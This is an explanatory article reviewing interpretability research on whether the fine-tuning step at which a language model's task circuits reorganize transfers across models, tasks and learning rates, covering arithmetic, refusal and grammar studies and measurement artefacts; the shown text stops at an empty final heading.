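# Whether fine-tuning reorganization thresholds transfer across tasks, models and hyperparameters

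## What is a reorganization threshold, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

A reorganization threshold is the amount of fine-tuning after which a neural network begins to change which of its internal parts carry out a task. The idea belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its components. Researchers in that field have found that further training sometimes leaves a task with the same parts and sometimes shifts it to others. If the shift had a known starting point, measured in training steps or examples, one could ask whether that threshold transfers, meaning that the number found on one model and task also holds for another.

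### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the settings of a run

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Pretraining sets these weights by making the model predict enormous amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, narrower dataset, for instance to make the model answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or do arithmetic.

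Both kinds of training proceed in steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions on them are (the loss), works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it slightly that way. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch. The learning rate sets how far the weights move; Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a multiplier on the increase or decrease of each weight. During a run, a schedule typically raises the learning rate over a short warm-up and then lowers it. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Hyperparameters are the settings that practitioners choose before a run.

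They also choose which weights can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, often about 1% of the model's size.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights to add and subtract numbers within 100, using 4,000 of 5,000 problems for training. Each step used 32 examples, in four batches of eight, so an epoch took 125 steps and the two-epoch run took 250, of which the first 50 were warm-up. The learning rate was 0.000008 for full fine-tuning and 0.0003 for LoRA, nearly forty times higher. Both methods raised accuracy from 47% to about 97%. At step 200, the two runs had processed the same amount of data but had little else in common.

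### Circuits, and two ways of changing them

The models are transformers, stacks of layers whose main components are attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons process the information at a single position. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task.

A competent language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that produces most of this preference in Pythia-1B, a research model with saved copies from all stages of its pretraining. Ten neurons at the subject detect whether it is plural, a head in layer 13 carries that information to the end of the phrase,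 and eight neurons there convert it into a preference for one verb form. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average value removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Substituting the activity from the same phrase with the subject's number reversed moved the preference 83% of the way to what the model gives for that other phrase. The paper does not present the circuit as complete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

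This circuit clearly underwent reorganization, meaning a change in which components or connections do a task. At step 2,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run, the model already chose the right verb in 99% of test pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information. By step 18,000 the layer-13 head had become the most important one, and it stayed so until the end of the run. Neurons that had fed one of the old heads gradually came to feed the new one. Accuracy at the last step was 95%, so the change would have been almost invisible in a test of behaviour alone. Because this happened in pretraining, it shows that reorganization can occur, but not that fine-tuning causes it.

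Training can also reweight an existing circuit, which means making it act more strongly or in new circumstances. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their activity without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Heads of this kind were already active before any assistant training. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. In chat format, this model abandoned correct answers after hints at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads identified beforehand in a sister model still undid more than half of its switches, so largely the same heads produced the behaviour even though it had changed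 a great deal. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, strengthened the effect of the hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

Reweighting and reorganization are harder to separate than these examples suggest. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic runs, the circuit's components stayed largely the same, but its connections changed two to three times as much as the components did. This change counts as reweighting if we compare components, but as reorganization if we compare connections. Earlier studies had reported that fine-tuning only adds components to a circuit, but Wang and colleagues point out that those studies used tasks the pretrained model was already good at.

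*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures change by summing how much each connection's causal effect on the output has shifted. That sum can rise when the same connections simply act more strongly. The paper reserves the word "reorganization" for runs in which the sum is large and the circuit found also differs between samples of the data. A threshold for reorganization in that sense may not be the point at which the first head changes function.

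### The units of a threshold

The onset is the point in one run at which the measured change begins. Calling that point a threshold makes the stronger claim that reorganization begins at a certain amount of training. One can read an onset off a graph, but the graph does not show which unit to use for the threshold.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that the circuit in the arithmetic run above had begun to change at step 100. By then the model would have seen 3,200 examples, or 0.8 of an epoch, so all three numbers describe the same moment. If the batch size were doubled to 64, the change would come at step 100 again, after 6,400 examples, if it depends on the number of steps, but at step 50 if it depends on the number of examples. Runs with identical settings can't distinguish these possibilities, no matter how many there are. Even "examples" is ambiguous, since training on 3,200 different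 problems is not the same as training on 320 problems ten times each.

Published findings report the timing of reorganization in different units. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, use steps. They found that the internal activity of the model Gemma-3-1B changed fastest near step 20, but they tracked the geometric shape of that activity over a fixed set of prompts, not circuits. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) uses epochs. It tracked the circuits for factual knowledge in a model of about a billion weights during continued pretraining, and found that their overlap with the original circuits fell sharply within the first epoch. The length of an epoch, however, depends on the size of the dataset.

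Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, use a more unusual unit, the score on the new task. They fine-tuned a model with three billion weights on science questions and describe a "breaking point" in terms of that score. While the score was low, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning disturbed the original circuit about equally. At high scores their effects differed, and after two epochs the supervised model kept 59.0% of the original circuit's heads, while the reinforcement learning model kept 72.5%. A score is useful because it measures what the training has achieved, whatever the batch size. But it is specific to one test, and 65% on science questions has no obvious equivalent in translation.

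Training loss has the same drawback and, more seriously, can plateau while the model's internals are still changing. Weight distance, the size of the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, avoids this second problem and seems to be the most direct measure of change in the model. It depends on the learning rate, the schedule and the number of steps, so what looks like a threshold in steps may actually be a threshold in weight distance.

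### Three strengths of transfer

The strongest claim, fixed-number transfer, is that reorganization begins at the same step in all models, tasks and settings, so *n* = *c*, where *n* is the step at which it begins and *c* is a constant. This claim is easy to refute, and the limited evidence so far weighs against it. Malhotra and colleagues found the peak near step 20 for every seed and training objective they tried on Gemma-3-1B, but it came earlier in models with 3.8 and 7 billion weights. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found different onsets within a single training setup. Its index of the model's state flipped at step 9 for one test sentence, almost entirely in that one step, but had already flipped before fine-tuning began for another. That index is not a circuit measurement either, but if onsets differ between sentences in the same setup, a shared onset across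 models would be surprising.

A weaker claim, rescaled transfer, is that the threshold transfers after correcting for known settings. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed, then the product of *n* and the learning rate transfers, but *n* alone does not. A developer could take the constant from someone else's paper, plug in their own learning rate and batch size, and predict the threshold without measuring anything.

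*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best illustration of such a correction, though for representations rather than circuits. The researchers pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in what they wrote, but took orders of magnitude more steps to lose the internal representations that let them interpret those rules when reading. The researchers repeated this at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The curves for behaviour coincided when they multiplied the steps by the learning rate, while the curves for representations coincided only when they multiplied by its square. This is consistent with a picture in which steady pushes on the weights add up while random ones partly cancel. Tripling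 the learning rate therefore makes the behaviour change in a third as many steps and the representations in a ninth as many. Applying the behavioural correction to the representations would be off by a factor of three in that case, so rescaling correctly requires knowing which process is at work.

The weakest claim that still counts as transfer is formula-only transfer, in which one formula holds but its constant differs from model to model. The product of *n* and the learning rate is then fixed for each model, and measuring it takes at least one careful run per model, and perhaps one per task as well. In the grammar experiments, the time to suppress a rule also grew with the number of alternative rules that remained, and natural language has no such count to put into a formula. Formula-only transfer would still be useful, since a developer who had measured the constant could change the learning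 rate without repeating the measurement.

All three claims are about predicting the onset in a setting where nobody has measured it. This is much harder than fitting a curve to onsets that are already known, which does not count as transfer.

### Why a threshold would matter

Developers often fine-tune models that somebody else has already trained to be safe. A reliable threshold would tell them how much further training leaves that safety training in place, but only if it were measured on the right circuit. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that in small controlled models, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an old capability and leaves the capability itself intact. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought the old behaviour back. The paper concludes that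 a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task. If safety training is such a wrapper, it could fail long before any large circuit reorganizes, and developers relying on a threshold measured on the large circuit would wrongly believe that the safety training was intact.

The opposite worry is that an unwanted ability will survive fine-tuning meant to remove it. Luo and colleagues also pretrained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French in well under 100 steps. But when French returned to the training data, the model recovered it immediately, unless the English-only training had gone on long enough for the internal representations of French to start decaying. In this case, a developer could use a threshold to tell when the model has begun to lose a suppressed ability.

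Interpretability findings go out of date in a similar way. Some methods locate the components responsible for a skill and train only those, assuming that the same components stay responsible during training. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion weights and found that training 800 components from the circuit for arithmetic worked hardly better than training 800 chosen at random. When they took the circuit from a copy of the model that had already been fine-tuned, the method had a substantial advantage. A threshold would be the point in fine-tuning after which the earlier circuit is out of date. The same paper gives reasons to doubt that one threshold would suit every circuit. Circuits moved more when the task relied on attention heads, and less when the model had already mastered the task.

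Few studies have tested a circuit threshold directly. The "breaking point" reported by Rojas Nunez and colleagues comes close, but it rests on a single model, and they say it needs to be confirmed on other models, tasks and optimization settings. Gupta and colleagues know of no earlier study that tracked a hint-following circuit through the stages of post-training, and stages are far too coarse to show when reorganization begins. Much of the evidence on transfer therefore comes from related measurements, such as losses, behaviour, the geometry of internal activity, and circuits during pretraining.

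## Do circuits change suddenly or gradually during fine-tuning?

The few studies that have followed circuits through fine-tuning mostly found gradual change, and none has established a threshold. In its review of related work, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) lists two studies that track circuits across fine-tuning checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save at intervals during a run. Comparing circuits only before and after training can't show when the change happened.

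A change counts as sudden if most of it happens within a small part of the run. A large difference between distant checkpoints could come from a jump or from steady change, so checkpoints need to be close together to show which occurred.

Measuring behaviour is a poor substitute for this kind of tracking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, an ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Its example is grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training data suddenly starts answering new cases correctly. The circuit for the general solution grows while the network still relies on memorization, and the test score jumps only once that circuit dominates.

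### Arithmetic circuits settle as accuracy rises

Wang and colleagues extracted circuits from the pretrained model and from ten checkpoints of each fine-tuning run. Their tasks covered addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and linear functions. To find a circuit, they ran the model on a problem and on a corrupted version, such as one with the plus sign changed to a minus. They scored each connection by how much its activity differed between the two versions, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly that activity affected the result. They kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. These circuits reproduced more than 70% of the full model's performance at every checkpoint and also before fine-tuning, when the model got most answers wrong.

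To measure how much a circuit changed over a run, they used a single formula:

change rate = (1/*n*) × Σ (Δ*s* / *S*₀) × 100%

Here *n* is the number of intervals between checkpoints, Δ*s* is the number of components that enter or leave the circuit during one interval, and *S*₀ is the number of components in the original circuit. The sum is over all intervals. The same formula works for connections, and applying it to both gives the two- to threefold gap between connections and components.

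However, the change rate is an average, so it doesn't show when the changes happened. A hypothetical circuit with 1,000 connections, tracked over ten intervals, would have a change rate of 10% whether 100 connections changed in every interval or all 1,000 changed in a single one. The counts for each interval are more informative. They fell steadily as accuracy rose, so the circuits changed most at the beginning and then settled.

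This is not what we would expect if a circuit stayed stable up to some threshold and then reorganized. However, a threshold could still lie before the first checkpoint. The run on sums within 100 lasted 250 steps, so the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints would be at step 25. That is after the peak near step 20 that Malhotra and colleagues found in another model's internal activity.

The same pattern appeared in models with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights, and the largest model's circuit changed the most. It also appeared under full fine-tuning, LoRA and two other methods that train only a few weights. The method with the fewest trainable weights changed the circuit less than LoRA did. This fits the idea that reorganization depends on how far training can move the weights, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that distance.

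Wang and colleagues varied the training settings much less. Every run used 32 examples per step, 50 warm-up steps and the same weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Learning rates ranged from 0.000004 to 0.000008 for full fine-tuning and from 0.0002 to 0.0004 for LoRA, but they changed only when the task or method did, so no comparison isolates the learning rate's effect on a task's circuit. Jain and colleagues found their thin wrappers at small learning rates, so the learning rate may affect what kind of change occurs as well as when it occurs.

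The warm-up always lasted 50 steps, which was a tenth of the 500-step runs on number sequences but half of the 100-step runs on multiplication and division. Wang and colleagues list no learning-rate decay after the warm-up, but if the rate did fall, smaller steps alone could explain some of the convergence. Their results therefore show that the circuits converged, but not whether convergence depends on the number of steps, the number of examples or how far the weights moved.

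### Closer tracking, and a circuit that changes faster over time

Chen and colleagues, in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured circuits far more often, at 20 points in each of ten epochs. They compared each circuit with the original one, so a long stable period followed by a jump should have stood out in their curves. They describe a drift, which they call "free evolution", and report no step at which it begins. Attention heads changed more than the neuron layers throughout training, and circuits changed considerably even on tasks that the model had already fully mastered. Larger datasets made the circuits more consistent between samples of the data but had no clear effect on how much they changed, which is some evidence against a simple threshold in the number of training examples.

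Refusal circuits changed more per interval as safety training went on, whereas circuits in the arithmetic runs changed less. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the pretrained Llama-3-8B on examples of safe answers. At successive checkpoints, they extracted the circuit of neurons the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Circuits from neighbouring checkpoints overlapped by 98% at first, but by 78% after 20 checkpoints.

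Yu and colleagues call this a gradual drift, but some of the apparent continuity may come from their method, which began each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. When they searched a single checkpoint several times from scratch, the resulting circuits shared only 26% of their neurons on average, though each could produce refusals by itself.

Neither pattern includes a jump, but change slows down in one and speeds up in the other. The tasks, models, training data and circuit methods all differed, so the cause is unclear. The difference suggests that a rule such as "most reorganization happens early" would not hold everywhere.

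### The evidence for a "breaking point"

Rojas Nunez and colleagues make the most direct claim of a threshold. They grouped their science-question models by score on the new task: below 50%, from 50% to 65%, and above 65%. They then measured what share of the original circuit's heads remained. Retention was similar under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at low scores. It fell under both methods as scores rose, but more steeply under supervised fine-tuning. At peak performance, the reinforcement learning model retained 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the supervised model. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning switches from conservative adaptation to aggressive reconfiguration at high scores.

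Three groups are too few to show such a switch. A curve that steepens gradually would produce the same pattern, and the groups are too broad to locate a break if there were one. When the change appears to happen also depends on whether it is plotted against score or time. Most of the change comes at high scores, but in the high-scoring runs, supervised fine-tuning removed 36.5 points of the original circuit in the first epoch and only 4.5 in the second. Both can be true if the model reaches a high score quickly.

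The size of the circuits causes another problem. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 attention heads, and the circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained about 265. In the paper's overall comparison, the supervised model kept 52% of the original heads, but a random selection of 265 heads would include about 46% of them. Retention was already close to chance and had little room to fall further, which may partly explain the slowdown in the second epoch.

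Reinforcement learning also does not give a clean baseline. According to the paper's method section, the researchers applied it to the model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with the plot over epochs, where both models start with the whole original circuit. In that plot, retention under reinforcement learning fell to 69.8% after one epoch and then rose to 72.5%. If the rise is real, a model can regain heads it had stopped using, so crossing a threshold need not be permanent. But a rise of 2.7 points in a single model could easily be noise in the circuit search.

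### Behaviour changes quickly, representations slowly

Luo and colleagues offer a better reason to expect more than one threshold in the same run. They used an artificial grammar, which let them specify exactly what the model should have learned. The grammar builds a sequence of 16 symbols as a tree. A top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on for four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The fine-tuning data used only three of them, which removed half of the rules without adding new ones.

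The researchers measured behaviour by counting how often the deleted rules appeared in sequences the model generated. To measure representations, they replaced part of an input with an equivalent part built from a deleted rule, then compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 meant that the model still represented the two parts as equivalent. The model had only 12.6 million weights, which made it practical to continue some runs for ten million steps.

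The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from one half to almost zero, starting with the rules at the bottom of the tree. The time this took was proportional to *k*^(*ℓ*/2), where *k* is the number of expansions kept and *ℓ* is the level. With three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 throughout and began to fall only long afterwards, at about the same time for the three levels measured. A single run therefore had four onsets in behaviour and a much later one in the representations.

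Simple arithmetic explains why the two processes respond differently to the learning rate, η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that changes each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the error signal. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves about η*t* in *t* steps, so it takes *d*/η steps to move a distance *d*. If the updates point in random directions, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√*t*, so the same distance takes (*d*/η)² steps. Behaviour followed the *d*/η formula, while representations followed (*d*/η)². Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew with the square root of the number of steps, as the random-update explanation predicts.

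To test that explanation, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down symbols that were already very unlikely. Suppression of the deleted rules levelled off, but the representations decayed just as before, so continued suppression was not causing the decay. In another test, they added a pull towards the pretrained weights. The model still suppressed the deleted rules on the usual schedule, but its representations survived the whole run when the pull was strong enough. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the model lose its representations earlier.

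These tests are strong evidence against a fixed step threshold for representations. A drift already under way during the measured curve's long flat stretch caused the later fall, even though the curve looks like a threshold. Adding one setting could delay the onset past the end of a ten-million-step run.

The threshold a developer finds will therefore depend on whether they monitor the model's output or its representations. The output changes early, so a developer who monitors it may wrongly conclude that the old ability has gone. The representations change much later, and a developer who monitors only those will miss the period when the ability is present but unused. Luo and colleagues did not trace the connections that carry out the task, so circuits could change on either schedule or neither.

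The fast change in behaviour and the slow change in representations aren't completely separate, either. The researchers trained a simplified version of the model with fixed internal features. It began to suppress the bottom-level rules as quickly as the full model did, but took longer on the higher levels. Some internal adjustment must therefore contribute to the fast phase, even though the representations of the deleted rules stay intact.

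The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues found the separation in a small English-French model and also in an English-Turkish one. They then fine-tuned two far larger models on uniformly formatted Python code, using the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an existing programming model, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. In these models, the two timescales separated only "in limited cases".

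### Predicting the final circuit from a very small update

If fine-tuning reorganized a circuit abruptly, the first few updates might contain little information about the circuit that eventually forms. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to use the information in these early updates. *Navigating by Old Maps*, which all three had worked on, found that the original circuit is a poor guide to the later one.

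They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, for one epoch on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the normal learning rate. This barely changed the model, but it showed which way training would push the weights. They then estimated how important each component would become if the weights kept moving in that direction:

*E*(final) ≈ *E*(θ) + ½ [*S*(θ) + *S*(θ + *K*Δθ)] · *K*Δθ

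In this formula, θ is the original weights and Δθ is the small update. *E* is a component's causal effect on the output, and *S* is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights move. *K* sets how many times further than the small update to extrapolate. The formula adds the average rate of change, multiplied by the distance, to the present effect. The researchers averaged the result over ten values of *K* and ranked the components.

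On four tasks, the extrapolated ranking shared 28% to 36% of its top 50 components (14 to 18) with the ranking after full fine-tuning. The original model's ranking shared 18% to 24%, and a ranking taken directly from the slightly trained model shared 18% to 22%, so the improvement came from extrapolating. The overlap doubled from 18% to 36% for predicting pronouns, but rose only from 24% to 28% for completing descriptions of computer code.

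This is modest evidence against a sharp threshold. The direction of the first updates already identifies some of the components that matter at the end, which would be surprising if an unrelated later event determined the new circuit. But the method missed about two thirds of the top 50 components, and it is hard to judge how bad that is without knowing how closely the circuits from two ordinary fine-tuning runs would agree.

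Another reason for caution is that an update from 1% of the data predicted the final circuit better than one from 10%, although updates from one or two examples gave erratic results. If training moved the weights along a straight line, a larger sample should have given the same direction with less noise. The researchers attribute the worse result at 10% to noise in the larger update and less room for extrapolation. Another explanation would be that the path bends during training, which would limit how far any early update can predict.

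A correct prediction of the final circuit doesn't rule out a sudden change, because the ranking would be the same whether the new components took over gradually or all at once. The formula also evaluates *S* at the extrapolated weights, which could already be past a threshold, so it may use information from after the change.

*K*, the distance to extrapolate, also does not correspond to a number of training steps. Chen, Zhu and Wang found the best range by comparing their predictions with a fully fine-tuned model. Values up to 10 worked best when the model was already good at the task, while values from 10 to 80 worked when its initial accuracy was near zero. So *K* did not transfer between tasks without adjusting for what the model could already do.

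## Can the measurement create a threshold that the circuit does not have?

The measurement can create a threshold that the circuit lacks, both in tests of behaviour and in circuit searches. A test of behaviour may show no change while a preference grows steadily, until the preference is strong enough to change the model's answer. A circuit search classifies each component as inside or outside the circuit, so a component whose importance grows slowly still enters the circuit all at once.

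### How a steady change comes to look sudden

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With only two candidate answers, the probability *p* of the right one depends only on the score gap *g*, which is its score minus the wrong answer's:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

Suppose that in an invented fine-tuning run the gap starts at −5 and rises by 0.1 at every step.

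| Step | Score gap | Probability of the right answer | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.01 | wrong |
| 30 | −2 | 0.12 | wrong |
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 70 | 2 | 0.88 | right |
| 100 | 5 | 0.99 | right |

The probability rises by 0.11 in the first 30 steps, by 0.76 in the next 40 and by 0.11 in the last 30. Accuracy, which counts only the top answer, goes from zero to one at step 50. A plot of accuracy alone would show a threshold there, although the gap grows no faster at step 50 than at any other step.

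Doubling the rate of rise moves the flip to step 25, and so does starting from a gap of −2.5. A threshold of 50 steps would therefore fail on a run with a different learning rate or an easier question. But the number of steps multiplied by the rate is 5 in both the slow run and the fast one, so a rule that rescales the threshold by the rate would predict the flip exactly for this question. A developer could find such a rule and wrongly take it as evidence about when circuits reorganize.

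Averaging over many questions can hide the effect. If the questions' starting gaps were spread evenly between −2 and −8, the answers would flip one after another between steps 20 and 80, and average accuracy would rise in a straight line. Apparent thresholds are therefore more likely on single prompts than on large, varied tests.

### Jumps between near-synonyms

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, by Vaibhav Prakash and Jayasri Dontabhaktuni, looks for this effect in real models. They fine-tuned the models on ten sentences whose correct last word has a close alternative. For example, "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet" should end in "longing", but "yearning" fits almost as well.

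A model stores each word as a vector, a list of numbers that acts as a direction in space. The overlap *G* between two words is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 0.85 for "longing" and "yearning", but only 0.30 for "purpose" and "meaning". The researchers combined these overlaps with the model's probabilities in a single index:

Φ = Σ *pᵢ* (*G*²(*i*, right) − *G*²(*i*, rival))

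The index counts each word *i* toward the right answer or the rival, whichever it resembles more, in proportion to the word's probability *pᵢ*. It turns positive when the right answer's total exceeds the rival's.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni computed Φ after each of 50 steps of full fine-tuning on SmolLM-360M, at a learning rate of 0.00002. For "longing", the sentence that flipped at step 9, the largest change in one step was 33.7 times the average. For "purpose", Φ rose from the first step, and the largest change was only 4.3 times the average. During the jump for "longing", Φ rose by 0.69 while the score gap between the two words grew by only 0.009. They conclude that the model changed smoothly and that the softmax produced the jump.

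The softmax alone can't have produced this jump. Its steepest slope in the two-answer formula is 0.25, so a gap that grows by 0.009 raises the probability by about 0.002 at most. The paper reports that the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95 in that step, which requires its score to rise by about 2.9 relative to the alternatives. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers gave all word vectors the same length when they measured the gap, so their gap is not the one that enters the softmax. The true scores must have moved much further in that one step, and the paper doesn't show that they moved smoothly.

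The size of the jump is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If the model were certain of "longing", Φ would be 1 − 0.85², or 0.28, but the paper reports 0.95 after the jump. The general point about softmax is mathematically sound, but this example is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

### Two thresholds in the learning rate

The researchers then trained the same model at five learning rates, which gave 50 combinations of sentence and rate. They describe the results using the product of a sentence's overlap and the learning rate. When this product was above about 1.19 × 10⁻⁶, the right word overtook its rival during the run. It did so gradually up to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, and mostly in a single step above that. The higher boundary is based on one sentence, since "purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and abruptly at 0.00003.

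Both thresholds are learning rates measured in runs of fixed length, and fixing the length can create a threshold. With LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0002, Φ stayed negative for the first four epochs and then turned positive. At 0.00005, it stayed negative for all ten epochs. If a quarter of the learning rate means four times as many steps, the slower run would have needed more than 16 epochs for Φ to turn positive, so it may have ended too early.

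The paper's approximate derivation supports this suspicion. In it, the right word wins once η × *T* × (1 − *G*) reaches about 1, where η is the learning rate and *T* the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps should halve the learning rate needed. The fitted rule leaves out *T*. It also uses *G* where the derivation has 1 − *G*, so closer synonyms flip at lower learning rates under the rule but need higher ones under the derivation. The paper presents the rule as an empirical boundary and does not claim to have derived it.

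### What happens when the word vectors can't move

A jump in Φ could also come from a sudden rearrangement of the word vectors. To test this, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni repeated the experiment with LoRA, which left those vectors frozen. Sharp jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M, where nine of ten sentences had shown them, and in GPT-2-medium, where all ten had. In Pythia-70M, however, Φ still jumped for some sentences, so jumps don't require the word vectors to change.

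In LLaMA-3.2-1B, all ten sentences jumped whether or not the vectors were frozen. The researchers first suspected that a separate output matrix could still change, but they found that the model uses the same frozen matrix for input and output. They have no explanation for the result.

The jumps in SmolLM-360M may have disappeared under LoRA because training had become too slow. At the same learning rate, LoRA pushed the score gap about 35 times more weakly than full fine-tuning did, and six of the nine sentences analysed flipped in the last two steps or not at all.

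One apparent jump under LoRA, for the tenth sentence, came from the measurement. Φ covers only the most probable words, which together hold 95% of the probability, and this set changes during training. When the researchers kept the set fixed, the jump disappeared.

The paper concludes that the discontinuity lies entirely in the softmax. The frozen vectors rule out one alternative, but LoRA was still training the attention layers, and a circuit there could have changed abruptly. The researchers measured no circuits, so they can't tell whether one did. They also presented the ten sentences in the same order in every experiment, so they did not test whether the order matters.

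### Predicting the critical learning rate of an unseen model

The same paper makes a rare attempt to predict a threshold before measuring it. For each model, the researchers divided the product of overlap and standard LoRA learning rate by the product at which the right word begins to win. A ratio above 1 means the standard rate is higher than the critical one. The ratio was 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83 in three models whose word vectors are similarly crowded together, with a mean of 1.70.

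They then tested a fourth model of this type, gpt-neo-125m, which they had not used in any fit. Its average overlap is 0.971 and its standard learning rate is 0.0001, so the predicted threshold was 0.971 × 0.0001 / 1.70, or 5.71 × 10⁻⁵. Training the model at a range of learning rates gave a measured threshold of 5.83 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2.1% higher.

At face value, this is rescaled transfer, because the constant came from other models. But it is a single success, and the three constants that were averaged span a threefold range. Used individually, they would have given predictions from 41% too low to 85% too high. The result also depends on which value counts as standard for each model. The researchers used 0.0002 for SmolLM-360M and 0.0001 for gpt-neo-125m. With 0.0001 for both, the same calculation would have missed by about 35%.

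The study's other results fit formula-only transfer better. The threshold varied 2.4-fold across five models under full fine-tuning and 19-fold under LoRA, so a developer would need a set of trial runs for each new model. Even then, the formula would predict only the learning rate at which one word overtakes another within a given run, not the step at which a circuit reorganizes.

### Some sudden changes may be real

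Softmax also operates inside the circuit, where it sets how much an attention head reads from each earlier position. Small changes in the weights could therefore make a head switch its attention quickly from one word to another, which would be a real change in what the head does.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a theoretical case for such jumps. It models how attention heads that copy earlier text emerge, and finds two competing solutions, one with little copying structure and one with a lot. As conditions change, the second becomes better than the first, and the amount of copying structure jumps. However, the theory describes which solution is best overall, and fine-tuning may take many steps to get from one to the other.

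Experiments on small models trained from scratch also suggest real transitions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed several measures across five seeds, and all of them shifted in the same range of epochs while the loss stayed smooth. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The paper argues that a measurement artefact would not make so many continuous measures shift together. But the measures all describe the models' output, so one artefact could distort all of them. Measurements of the models' internal components would be stronger evidence. Even those can be contentious, as in the dispute over a sudden change in LoRA weights during emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

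### Cut-offs turn gradual changes into membership changes

Circuit searches like Wang and colleagues' can make reweighting look like reorganization, because they keep only components that score above a cut-off. If a head's share of the total effect on the output rises steadily from 4% to 6% over 100 steps, it joins the circuit at step 50 with a cut-off of 5%, but at step 25 with a cut-off of 4.5%. The same problem arises if the method keeps a fixed number of top components instead, since a head can leave the circuit without changing when another head overtakes it.

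The choice of cut-off greatly affects the measured circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to four billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of components with the largest effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least a chosen share of the examples. When the share was 50%, the circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components kept for each example. For the same models, the mean coverage was 38.5% when a component had to be kept in every example.

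The method for estimating effects matters even more. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two common methods applied to the same task in the same model gave circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. An onset found with one method therefore can't be compared directly with an onset found with the other.

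The size of a circuit's components also affects how to interpret its stability. Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole layers of neurons as components. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same general-purpose layers. Such a circuit could look unchanged after fine-tuning even if the model had started to do the task in a new way. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, and the difference rose to 29.4 points, but they varied so much between examples that median coverage fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

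### Circuits differ even when the model stays the same

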